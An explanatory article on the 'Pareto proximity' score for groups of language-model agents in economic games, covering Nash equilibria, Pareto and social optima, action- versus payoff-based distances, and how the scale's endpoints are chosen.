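# Pareto proximity: scoring groups of AI agents between the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum

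## What are a Nash equilibrium, a Pareto optimum and a social optimum?

Pareto proximity is a score for how well a group of AI agents does together in a game. The best joint outcome scores 0, and a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour, scores 1. Lower is better, although the word "proximity" suggests the reverse. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) introduced the name in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, which compares 41 language models in six games from behavioural economics.

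Suppose ten agents finish a game with 160 points between them. If the most they could have earned was 170, they worked together almost perfectly. If it was 300, and they would have earned 100 by each looking after themselves, they did rather badly. To judge a group's score, we therefore need to know both the highest total it could have earned and the total it would have earned if each agent had looked after itself, and game theory has definitions for both.

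In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' actions as well as their own. Each player has a set of possible actions, and every combination of the players' actions gives each player a payoff. The payoff is a number that is higher the more the player prefers the outcome. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. It can be a single action (a pure strategy) or a random choice among actions with set probabilities (a mixed strategy), such as cooperating with probability 0.9. Kumar and colleagues put the rules and payoffs into each agent's prompt, so in their games a payoff is a number of points.

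### The prisoner's dilemma and its equilibrium

The best-known game of this sort is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied such a game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Flood and Dresher doubted that the equilibria of a game are its natural "solutions" and thought they had found a counterexample. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

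If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives A a higher payoff in both cases, so it is a strictly dominant action. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each player's strategy is a best response, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative given what the others are doing (Apt, 2011, *A Primer on Strategic Games*). Of the four outcomes, only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. When one agent exploits the other, the victim can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

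Mixed strategies do not add a second equilibrium. If B cooperates with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. The difference, 1 + *q*, is always positive, so giving cooperation any weight lowers a player's expected payoff. Some other games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but, as the *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) notes, it may be a mixed one. A finite game therefore always has an equilibrium that can serve as one end of a scale, and often has more than one.

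An equilibrium is a point of stability, not a forecast or a recommendation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, pairing each of four language models with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. When the prompt asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in almost all of them. The paper measured only distance from the equilibrium, so the full cooperators received the highest possible score, 2.00, and Llama-3-8B received 0.04. These scores show how far each pair was from equilibrium play, but not whether the pair was better off as a result. Measuring that also requires the other end of the scale, the social optimum.

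### Pareto optima and the social optimum

The least controversial way to compare two outcomes is to call one better if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A Pareto optimum, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is an outcome where any change that helps one player hurts another. Many authors call such an outcome "Pareto efficient".

Mutual defection fails this test because moving to mutual cooperation raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 3. Mutual cooperation passes because every other outcome leaves at least one agent with less than 3. The two outcomes in which only one agent defects also pass. If A defects while B cooperates, B gets 0, but the outcome is still a Pareto optimum because any other outcome would give A less than its current 5. The Nash equilibrium is therefore the only one of the four outcomes that is not a Pareto optimum, as Apt points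 out.

CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes*, a chapter of an open-access economics textbook, works through a version of the same game in which two farmers choose how to control pests. It has the same three Pareto optima, and the Pareto criterion does not rank them. A Pareto optimum is also not always a Pareto improvement on a non-optimal outcome. In the game above, moving from mutual defection to the outcome in which A exploits B raises A's payoff from 1 to 5 but lowers B's from 1 to 0, so the criterion does not rank those two outcomes either.

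Social welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, and the social optimum is the outcome where that sum is highest. Mutual cooperation totals 6, each of the exploitative outcomes 5, and mutual defection 2, so mutual cooperation is the only social optimum. A social optimum is always a Pareto optimum, because a change that helped one player and hurt nobody would raise a total that is already the highest possible. But a Pareto optimum is not always a social optimum. CWI's *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a lecture chapter from the Amsterdam institute for mathematics and computer science, gives the exploitative outcomes of this game as examples.

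Mutual cooperation does not give the highest total payoff in every prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector earned 7 instead of 5. Defection would still dominate, and both agents would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but their combined payoff would be 7 when only one defected and 6 when both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this cannot happen in a symmetric game if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. The original payoffs meet this condition, since 3 is more than 2.5, but raising the lone defector's payoff to 7 raises the average to 3.5. Constant cooperation is then not even a Pareto optimum if mixed strategies are allowed. If both agents independently cooperated with probability 0.9, each would expect about 3.07 points, slightly more than the 3 they get from cooperating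 every time.

Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth as much to one player as to another. The Nash equilibrium and the Pareto optimum don't require this assumption. If all of A's payoffs are doubled, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium and the same three outcomes remain Pareto optima, but the social optimum becomes the outcome in which A exploits B, which now totals 10, against 9 for mutual cooperation. The assumption looks harmless in experiments where every agent earns the same kind of point, but it is less obviously harmless when the agents act for different people.

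Kumar and colleagues define a Pareto optimum in the standard way and then write that "hence it represents the socially efficient outcome". That does not follow, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Their summary of the six games makes it clearer what they measure against, since its "Pareto" column contains the socially optimal outcome of each game. "Pareto" in "Pareto proximity" should therefore be read as one selected Pareto optimum, usually the social one. If it meant any Pareto optimum, the score would be close to useless here, because a pair in which one agent exploited the other in every round would be at a Pareto optimum and would score a perfect 0. Someone has to select the optimum, and the choice is open to argument where several outcomes tie for the highest total or where a fair split matters more than a large sum.

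### Where the equilibrium and the optimum lie in different games

How much the score can reveal depends on how far apart the two reference outcomes are, and this varies with the kind of game.

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when everyone does. The gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum is what the group loses through selfishness. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. A larger one is the common-pool resource game that Kumar and colleagues used, in which ten players share a pool of 100 tokens and each takes between 0 and 10. The game triples whatever remains and divides it equally. A player who takes one more token gains 1 and loses 0.3 from their share of the remainder, a net gain of 0.7, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. So everyone takes 10, and the group ends with 100 points instead of the 300 it would have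 had if everyone had taken nothing. Ten agents who finish with 160 points have taken 70 of the tokens and ended nearer the equilibrium than the optimum. The game also has exploitative Pareto optima. If one player takes 10 and the rest take nothing, the taker gets 37 points and the others get 27 each, which is Pareto optimal because any other outcome would give the taker less.

The gap between the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum can grow quickly with the size of the group. The CWI chapter on Pareto efficiency extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players by giving each player two points for every other player who cooperates, plus one point for defecting. With two players, the total is 4 points if everyone cooperates (the social optimum) and 2 if everyone defects (the Nash equilibrium). With ten players, the totals are 180 and 10.

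Some social dilemmas have no dominant selfish action. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, includes the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus a $2 bonus for the player who named it and minus a $2 penalty for the other. If both name $5, they receive $10 in total, but each could do better by naming $4. The best reply to $4 is $3, and the undercutting stops only when both name $2 and receive $4 in total. This equilibrium is as bad for the group as the one in the prisoner's dilemma, but players have to reason through several steps to find it.

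Coordination games are different because the social optimum can itself be an equilibrium. These games have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and the players have to reach a good one. Ajorlou, in *Introduction to Network Models*, gives an example with two partners. If both work hard they get 2 each, if both shirk they get 0, and if only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 1. Each partner does best by matching the other, so both working and both shirking are equilibria, but only both working is the social optimum. Kumar and colleagues used a ten-player coordination game called the Weakest-Link game. Each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus their own. When everyone picks the same effort, a player who raises theirs alone by a point loses 1, and a player who lowers theirs alone by a point gains 1 from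 the reduced effort but loses 2 from the lower minimum. There are therefore eleven equilibria in which everyone picks the same whole number, and they give each player from 0 to 10 points. Risk, rather than temptation, keeps players from the best equilibrium, because if a single player picks 0, everyone who picked 10 gets −10. Since the best equilibrium is already the 0 on the scale, the worst has to be the 1 for there to be a scale. Kumar and colleagues scored the game this way, so a score near 1 means excessive caution, whereas in the common-pool game it means taking too much.

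Some games have no gap because their only equilibrium is also the best outcome for everyone. In an example from CORE Econ, two farmers choose between growing rice and cassava. Self-interest leads each to grow the crop that suits their land, which gives both their highest possible payoff. Agents could still play such a game badly by planting the wrong crops, but Pareto proximity could not measure this because both ends of its scale are the same outcome.

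The score has nothing to measure in a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the payoffs add up to zero. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins a point if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the loser always wants to switch, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Every outcome of a zero-sum game is a Pareto optimum, as CWI's *Strictly Competitive Games* explains, since nobody can gain except at the other's expense. Every outcome is also a social optimum, since the total is always zero. The same is true of games whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed number, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Game Theory Course* groups with zero-sum games as "constant-sum". An individual agent can still play such a game poorly. Lekeas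 and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B drifted towards showing one side too often in Matching Pennies, which an alert opponent could exploit. But the opponent would win exactly what the model lost, so the pair's total would still be zero.

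## Should the distance be measured in actions or in payoffs?

Pareto proximity divides the group's distance from the optimum by the equilibrium's distance from the optimum. Both distances can be measured in actions or in payoffs. In the common-pool game, the equilibrium and the optimum are 10 tokens apart in how much each player takes and 200 points apart in the group's total payoff. Kumar and colleagues describe their score only as a "normalized distance", but the main quantities they track are all actions: average effort, extraction, contribution or withdrawal. Their scores therefore measure how the models behaved, and a reader who wants to know how well the groups did has to work it out from the rules of each game.

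### When the two versions agree

Measuring the distance in actions or in payoffs gives the same score if welfare is a linear function of the average action. If *x* is the average action, *o* its value at the optimum and *e* its value at the equilibrium, the action-based score is (*o* − *x*) / (*o* − *e*). If welfare equals *a* + *bx*, the payoff-based score is (*bo* − *bx*) / (*bo* − *be*), because the constant *a* drops out of both subtractions. The *b* then cancels, which leaves the action-based score.

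In the common-pool game, each token that a player takes lowers the group's total by 2 points, however many the others have taken, so welfare is 300 minus twice the number of tokens taken. The ten agents who took 70 tokens and finished with 160 points score 0.7 on both versions.

The two scores can disagree when players are able to punish each other. Kumar and colleagues also ran a version of this game in which players see what everyone took and can then spend tokens to punish members of their own group. Each token spent on punishment takes 1 point from the punisher and 2 from the target, so the group loses 3. If each of the ten players takes 5 tokens and nobody punishes anyone, both scores are 0.5. If each player also spends 2 tokens on punishment, the group loses another 60 points and the payoff-based score rises to 0.8. The action-based score stays at 0.5 because it counts only extraction,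 so it misses the loss from punishment.

### Where they disagree

Anyone can use Kumar and colleagues' rules to calculate both scores for a given set of actions. The examples below are calculations of this kind, not results from the study.

| Game | What the ten players do | Action-based score | Payoff-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool | Take 7 tokens each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weakest-Link | Nine choose effort 10, one chooses 0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
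| Collective Risk | Nine give 1 token per round, one gives nothing | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| O-Ring | Withdraw 5 units each | 0.17 | 1.36 |
| O-Ring | Withdraw 10 units each | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Public Goods | Give everything to the global pool | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In Weakest-Link, the lowest effort limits what everyone earns. When one player chooses 0 and the other nine choose 10, the nine earn −10 each and the group's total is −90. The total would be 100 if everyone chose 10, and 0 if everyone chose 0. The group's payoff is therefore almost twice as far from the optimum as the equilibrium payoff is, although its average effort of 9 is close to the optimal 10.

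If all ten players had chosen 9, the average would have been the same, but the group would have earned 90 points and scored 0.1 on both versions. The difference comes from the lowest effort, which can't be determined from the average. Kumar and colleagues report average efforts between 6.1 and 9.5 for some of the larger models. An average of 9.5 could give a payoff-based score of 0.05, if all ten players choose 9 in half of the rounds and 10 in the rest, or 0.95, if one player always chooses 5 and the others always choose 10.

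In Collective Risk, ten players each receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the group has to reach a threshold of 100 tokens in total contributions. If it falls short, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses all their savings. The smallest contribution that succeeds is exactly 100 tokens, for example 1 per player per round, which leaves the group with 900. (Kumar and colleagues put the fair share at about 1.25 per round, but that figure is right for eight players, not ten.) If nine players give their share and the tenth gives nothing, the group has contributed 90 tokens and saved 910, of which it can expect to keep 455. If nobody had given anything, it could have expected to keep 500. The payoff-based score is above 1 because the group is worse off than if everyone had been selfish.

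People make the same near misses. Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the original version of this game, in which six people with €40 each had to raise €120 together. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, and calls this "the worst possible outcome" because the groups could have expected more by investing nothing. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, only about half of the groups succeeded even when failure carried a 90% risk of losing everything. At that level of risk, a group that raised €118 would have an action-based score of 0.02 and a payoff-based score of 1.12.

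The O-Ring game shows that the two versions can rank groups in opposite orders. Each of ten players withdraws up to 10 units from a shared pool, losing 1 point per unit, and everyone receives 20 points if both subgroups of five produce at least 50. A subgroup's output depends on its members' withdrawals multiplied together, so a small cut by everyone reduces it sharply. Withdrawals of 6 each are just enough and leave the ten players with 140 points in total. At 5 each, output drops to about 23, nobody receives the reward, and the players lose 50 points. At 10 each, they withdraw more than they need but still receive the reward and finish with 100 points. The action-based formula gives a negative score for withdrawing more than 6, so the table ignores the sign and counts distance equally in both directions. Players who withdraw 5 then get a much better action-based score than players who withdraw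 10, even though they finish 150 points behind them.

In Public Goods, the action-based score counts only one of the two ways players can contribute. Each player divides 10 tokens between keeping them, a pool for their own group of five, and a global pool for all ten players. A token in the group pool becomes 2 points, and a token in the global pool becomes 1.5. The total is 100 points if everyone keeps everything, 200 if everyone gives everything to their group, and 150 if everyone gives everything to the global pool, which is halfway from the equilibrium to the optimum. But Kumar and colleagues' main measure for this game is the average contribution to the group pool, so the action-based score is the same whether players give everything to the global pool or keep it. An easy fix is to count each token in the global pool as half a token in the group pool, which would make the action-based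 and payoff-based scores agree.

### The case for scoring actions

Payoffs can depend much more on luck than actions do, so they are not always the better measure. The group that just missed the threshold in Collective Risk either keeps 910 points or loses everything. If it keeps the points, it scores −0.025, slightly better than the optimum, because it saved 10 tokens. If it loses them, it scores 2.25. The average over many runs approaches 1.11, but after 20 runs the standard error, a measure of how far such an average typically lies from the true value, would still be about 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 500 runs. The action-based score would be 0.1 every time. Kumar and colleagues resampled their 50 simulations per model and found that about 20 were enough to estimate the average actions accurately.

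Researchers can remove some of this noise by using expected payoffs. Since they know the risk is 50%, they can give the group 455 points whatever the draw turns out to be. But the score still jumps at the threshold. A group that contributes 99 tokens scores 1.12, and a group that contributes 100 scores 0. This gap is right as a measure of how the two groups did, because the missing token lost the first group half its savings on average, but it exaggerates a trivial difference in how cooperative the agents are.

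Measuring distance in actions also makes it easier to separate an agent's tendencies from its co-players' mistakes. In the Weakest-Link example, the nine players who did what the optimum required lost 10 points each, while the player who ruined the result lost nothing. Tewolde and colleagues accept that payoffs depend on co-players, writing that in games like theirs an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. They rescale payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the reverse of Pareto proximity, and average each model's payoffs over matches with every combination of models. In the basic games, GPT-4o was the only one of six models that still cooperated regularly. It scored −0.13 because the others exploited it, while they scored between 0.09 and 0.14. Reversed to match Pareto proximity, the scores are 1.13 for GPT-4o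 and 0.86 to 0.91 for the rest, so the most cooperative model had the worst payoff-based score.

This argument is weaker when all the players are copies of one model, because the co-players' mistakes are also mistakes by that model. If one copy in ten chooses zero effort, the average effort can still be 9, but the model is unreliable in a way that would matter in a real team.

Another way to isolate an agent is to hold its partners fixed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) does this in a collective-risk dilemma, comparing language models with the exact best response to their partners' behaviour. In the example above, if nine partners give 1 token per round, the tenth player keeps 90 points for certain by giving the missing 10 tokens and can expect only 50 by giving nothing, so free-riding is a mistake even for a selfish player. But if the nine partners give nothing, giving nothing is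 the best response, because a single player could reach the threshold only by giving up all 100 tokens. Neither version of Pareto proximity distinguishes these two cases.

A claim about how well a group did should rest on payoffs, preferably expected ones. Average actions are better for describing how a model tends to behave, but in a game like Weakest-Link they should be reported together with the lowest effort.

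### Nash distance

Nash distance is also based on actions, but its only reference points are Nash equilibria. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the frequencies with which each of two players chose each action as that player's mixed strategy, then take the straight-line distance from the pair's strategies to the nearest Nash equilibrium. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate every time, each player's frequencies of cooperation and defection both differ by 1 from their equilibrium values. The distance is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 2, the maximum.

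The measure suits Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's question of whether language models play equilibria. It doesn't require a social optimum, so there is no need to add different players' payoffs together. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action names, Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium 42% of the time, and Llama-3-70B never did.

But a pair that leaves an equilibrium can end up better or worse off. The larger models that reached a distance of 2.00 in the prisoner's dilemma did better than they would have at the equilibrium. Llama-3-8B reached the same distance in one of the random games, when the researchers had it always pick its most likely next word. Its two copies earned 5 points each per round, against 5 and 8 at the equilibrium. The equilibrium in that game is also the social optimum, so the pair was as far from both as it could be.

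A low Nash distance is just as ambiguous. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 points each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, so both have a Nash distance of 0. Pareto proximity, with the worse equilibrium as its upper anchor (the outcome that scores 1), would be 0 when both hunt stag and 1 when both hunt hare.

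The starkest case comes from the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between opera and football. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, again always picking the most likely word, alternated between the options but always chose differently from each other, so they earned nothing in 50 rounds. Their Nash distance was only 0.333, because each chose opera half the time, which is close to the game's mixed equilibrium, where one player chooses it two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. If they had matched each other's choices while alternating, they would have earned 3 points per round between them, the highest possible total, with the same Nash distance. Action-based Pareto proximity has the same weakness whenever payoffs depend on how the players'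 choices combine, because averages don't show which choices were made together.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) avoids the problem by plotting payoffs. Its chart shows every pair of payoffs that two bidding agents could obtain, with a dot for the result of each ten-round run. The prompt told the agents to establish low bids and to signal this by bidding well below the equilibrium. Over successive runs, their payoffs approached the Pareto front (the set of all Pareto optima) and settled at the social optimum. A chart like this shows both how far the agents moved from the equilibrium and whether the move helped them, but it needs one axis per player, so it is impractical for a game with ten players.

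## Which equilibrium and which optimum should fix the scale?

Both versions of the score are hard to interpret until a researcher chooses the equilibrium and the optimum that set the ends of the scale. The common-pool game has only one equilibrium and one social optimum, which leaves little to choose. Other games have several equilibria, several Pareto optima or both, and the same behaviour can score well or badly depending on which ones the researcher selects.

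### When the optimum is also an equilibrium

In three of the six games that Kumar and colleagues used, the outcome that scores 0 is itself a Nash equilibrium. One is Weakest-Link, where the players are in equilibrium whenever all ten choose the same effort, including the best possible effort of 10.

Another is O-Ring. A subgroup's production is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, multiplied by each of its five members' withdrawals as a fraction of 10. If all ten players withdraw 6 units, 70% of the pool remains and production is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or 54.4. This is just above the threshold of 50, so each player receives 20 points, or 14 after subtracting 6 for the withdrawal. If one player withdraws 5 instead, production in that player's subgroup drops to 45.7, the project fails, and the player loses 5 points instead of gaining 14. Withdrawing nothing would bring the player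 0, which is still less than 14. Everyone withdrawing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player's withdrawal can't make the project succeed.

Collective Risk has the same structure. A player who gives a fair share gets 90 points, compared with 50 for giving nothing, if the other nine give theirs, but does worse by giving if they give nothing. Kumar and colleagues call free-riding the "one-shot" equilibrium, which would be right if there were only one round, because the ten players would have to give all 100 of their tokens to reach the threshold and would have no savings left to protect. Over ten rounds, the threshold is only a tenth of what they receive, so a better equilibrium exists.

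In all three games, a score of 1 means that the group is at a bad equilibrium when a better one is available. Selfish players would prefer the better one and would have no reason to leave it, but doubt about each other keeps them from reaching it. Kumar and colleagues write that play close to the Nash equilibrium "indicates strategic individualism", which is a fair reading of the common-pool and public goods games but not of these three. They also fit a single regression to the scores from all six games. Larger models are associated with lower scores, but we can't tell from the coefficient whether those models are less selfish or better at coordinating.

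In the common-pool game with punishment, whether the social optimum is an equilibrium depends on the definition of equilibrium. Suppose nobody takes anything, and each player plans to spend 1 token punishing any member of their own subgroup who does. A player who took 10 tokens would gain 7 points but lose 8 to four punishments. Nobody gains by deviating, so the social optimum is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because once someone has taken tokens, a punisher gives up a point and, in a single round, gets nothing back. Game theorists exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are also in equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, which Kumar and colleagues use, everyone takes 10 tokens and nobody punishes.

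### Choosing among several equilibria

Kumar and colleagues use the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer one when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium in which both players choose the action that has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a version of the Stag Hunt as an example. Two agents earn 4 each if both choose a risky action and 2 each if both choose a safe one. If they choose differently, the safe agent gets 3 and the risky agent gets 0. Against a 50/50 partner, the safe action earns 2.5 on average and the risky one earns 2. Both playing safe is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, although each agent earns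 half as much as in the equilibrium where both choose the risky action. The risky action is better only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too.

Agents that learn by trial and error often end up at the safe equilibrium. At first they choose almost at random, so each agent's partner takes the risky action only about half the time, and playing safe earns a higher reward on average. Each agent then plays safe more often, which makes the risky action even worse for the other. Christianos and colleagues prevent this by having each agent assume that its partner will choose whichever action gives the agent the highest reward, which raises the estimated value of the risky action to 4 and of the safe one to 3. This is a good argument for the risk-dominant anchor, because a group that scores 1 has then done no better than simple learners that never solved the coordination problem.

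Coordination is much riskier with ten players. Suppose each of the other nine will either play their part in the optimum or contribute nothing. The table shows how likely each of them must be to play their part before a player does better by joining in than by contributing nothing. We calculated these probabilities from the published rules.

| Game | Gain from joining in if all nine do | Loss from joining in if any don't | Required probability for each of the nine |
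|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | 10 | 10 | 93% |
| O-Ring | 14 | 6 | 87% |
| Collective Risk | 40 | 5 | 78% |

The figure for Collective Risk assumes that players fix their contributions in advance, but in the game they see a running total and can make up a shortfall.

If each of the nine is 50% likely to play their part, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 512, so contributing nothing is risk-dominant in all three games by this test. It is also the worst equilibrium, because no equilibrium can give players less than they can secure alone, and a player who contributes nothing gets at least 0 in Weakest-Link and O-Ring and an expected payoff of at least 50 in Collective Risk. Using the worst equilibrium would therefore give the same scores in these games.

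In other games the two rules differ. Suppose two agents earn 4 each if they both choose A, 2 each if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a partner who chooses at random with equal odds, an agent earns 2 on average by choosing A and 1 by choosing B. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore also the social optimum, and both ends of the scale are at a total of 8 points. If the worst pure equilibrium is the upper anchor instead, the scale runs from a total of 8 points to a total of 4, and a pair that settles on B scores 1.

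But the worst equilibrium can be one that no sensible group would play. For example, the common-pool game could have a "quit" button that takes 100 points from every player if anyone presses it. Everyone pressing it is then an equilibrium, since no player can prevent the loss by holding back alone. This lowers the worst equilibrium total from 100 to −1,000, so a group that takes every token and never presses the button scores 0.15 instead of 1, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

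In a coordination game, the best equilibrium is often the optimum, so it is no use for fixing the scale. In social dilemmas with several equilibria, it sets a stricter standard, because a score below 1 means the group did better than it would in any equilibrium.

The average over all equilibria depends on how many there are of each kind. In the Stag Hunt above, the two pure equilibria have an average payoff of 3 per agent. Including the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent takes the risky action two-thirds of the time and earns 2.67, lowers the average to 2.89. The problem is much worse in Collective Risk, where any division of the 100 tokens is an equilibrium as long as nobody gives more than 50. A huge number of equilibria therefore leave the group with 900 points, and in only one does nobody give anything. The average would be almost exactly 900, which is also the optimum.

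The worst equilibrium is a reasonable default as long as it doesn't depend on an action like the quit button, which never helps the player who takes it. People don't necessarily end up there. According to Kumar and colleagues, people playing Weakest-Link usually settle at an average effort of about 3 to 4 within ten rounds, which would give an action-based score of 0.6 to 0.7.

### What changes when the game is repeated

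Agents that play several rounds and remember the earlier ones can base their behaviour on what has happened, for example by cooperating only as long as everyone else does. This creates many new equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, almost any achievable set of average payoffs can result from an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs include the 3 points each per round from constant cooperation, but also barely more than the 1 point each from constant defection.

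An indefinitely repeated game can have many Nash equilibria, so researchers usually fix the scale with the equilibrium of a single round. In the common-pool game, repetition adds better equilibria but none worse than this one. Any player can secure 10 points per round by taking 10 tokens, and 10 points is what each player gets in the single-round equilibrium, where everyone takes 10.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a simpler variant of the folk theorem (their Theorem 1). If a combination of actions *a* pays every player more than a Nash equilibrium *s*\* of the same game does, the players can earn the payoffs from *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the probability *δ* of another round is high enough. This holds even if *a* is not an equilibrium of the single game.

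The proof uses a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each player plays their part of *a* until anyone deviates, then plays their part of *s*\* forever. A player who deviates gains at most *M* once and loses *d*, the difference between the two payoffs, in every later round. Since each later round is less likely to happen than the one before, the expected loss is *d* × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), which equals *dδ*/(1 − *δ*). This grows without limit as *δ* approaches 1, so for a high enough *δ* it exceeds *M* and deviating leaves the player worse off. The threat is credible, unlike the one in the punishment game, because *s*\* is an equilibrium and nobody gains by refusing to carry it out.

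The required probability is often modest. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation is stable if *δ* is at least 0.5. In the common-pool game, a player who takes 10 tokens when nobody else takes any gains 7 points once and then loses 20 per round, so a *δ* of 0.26 is enough.

Theorem 1 also covers three other ways of changing a game:

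- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round but can see everyone's past behaviour, including whom they were playing against. They cooperate with partners in good standing and play *s*\* against the rest. A player who refuses to cooperate with a partner in bad standing keeps a good name.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them. The mediator plays *a* if everyone delegates and *s*\* for those who delegated if anyone doesn't, so a player who stays out can't get more than the equilibrium payoff.
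- **Contracts:** players can agree that anyone who plays their part of *a* collects a large payment from each of the others. Playing *a* then becomes the dominant action, and if everyone does it the payments cancel out.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in their social dilemmas it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect unconditionally and reject any contract. The usual upper anchor therefore remains available under all four changes. But a score of 0 no longer implies that the agents gave anything up for the group, since selfish agents could have cooperated for their own benefit.

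A known last round removes this explanation in games like the common-pool game. Selfish players take everything in the last round because there is no future to protect. They do so whatever happened before, so restraint in the second-to-last round can't earn a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the single game has only one equilibrium, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game is to play it every time. Kumar and colleagues show agents the current round number and the total, and most of their games last five rounds. Tewolde and colleagues set *δ* to 0.8, which also gives an average of five rounds, but no round is certain to be the last. (To reduce the role of luck, they run 15 rounds and weight each one by its chance of being reached.) Constant cooperation in a social dilemma would get the same score in both designs, but it is consistent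 with selfish reasoning only in the second.

This unravelling depends on the single game having only one equilibrium. In Weakest-Link, everyone choosing 10 is an equilibrium in every round, including the last, so knowing when the game ends gives nobody a reason to change.

### One optimum or the whole frontier?

The lower end of the scale involves a similar choice. A researcher can measure the distance to the social optimum or the shortest distance to the Pareto frontier, which contains every Pareto optimum. With the frontier, the researcher doesn't have to add one player's payoffs to another's or explain why one Pareto optimum is better than the rest.

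Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, used this distance to compare five learning algorithms. Pairs of algorithms played all 78 structurally different two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds. The researchers averaged the strategies from the last fifth of each match and counted the result as Pareto-optimal if its expected payoffs were within 0.1 of the frontier. They also checked whether the total payoff was within 5% of the maximum.

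In the 21 games where both players had the same favourite outcome, the two tests gave identical results because the frontier was a single point. In the other 57 games, 76% to 81% of matches reached the frontier, depending on the algorithm, but only 69% to 72% came close to the highest total. The gap was wider in 500 random three-player games, where 68% to 74% of matches reached the frontier and 44% to 49% came close to the highest total. With more players, there are usually more ways for an outcome to be somebody's favourite, so a group can reach the frontier without an especially high total.

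The frontier is also a poor opposite end for a scale that starts at the Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium can lie on the frontier. In the 57 games where the players' favourites differed, 85% to 90% of matches ended at an equilibrium, so roughly two-thirds or more must have ended at an equilibrium that was also on the frontier. If such an equilibrium is the upper anchor, its distance from the frontier is zero and the scale has no length.

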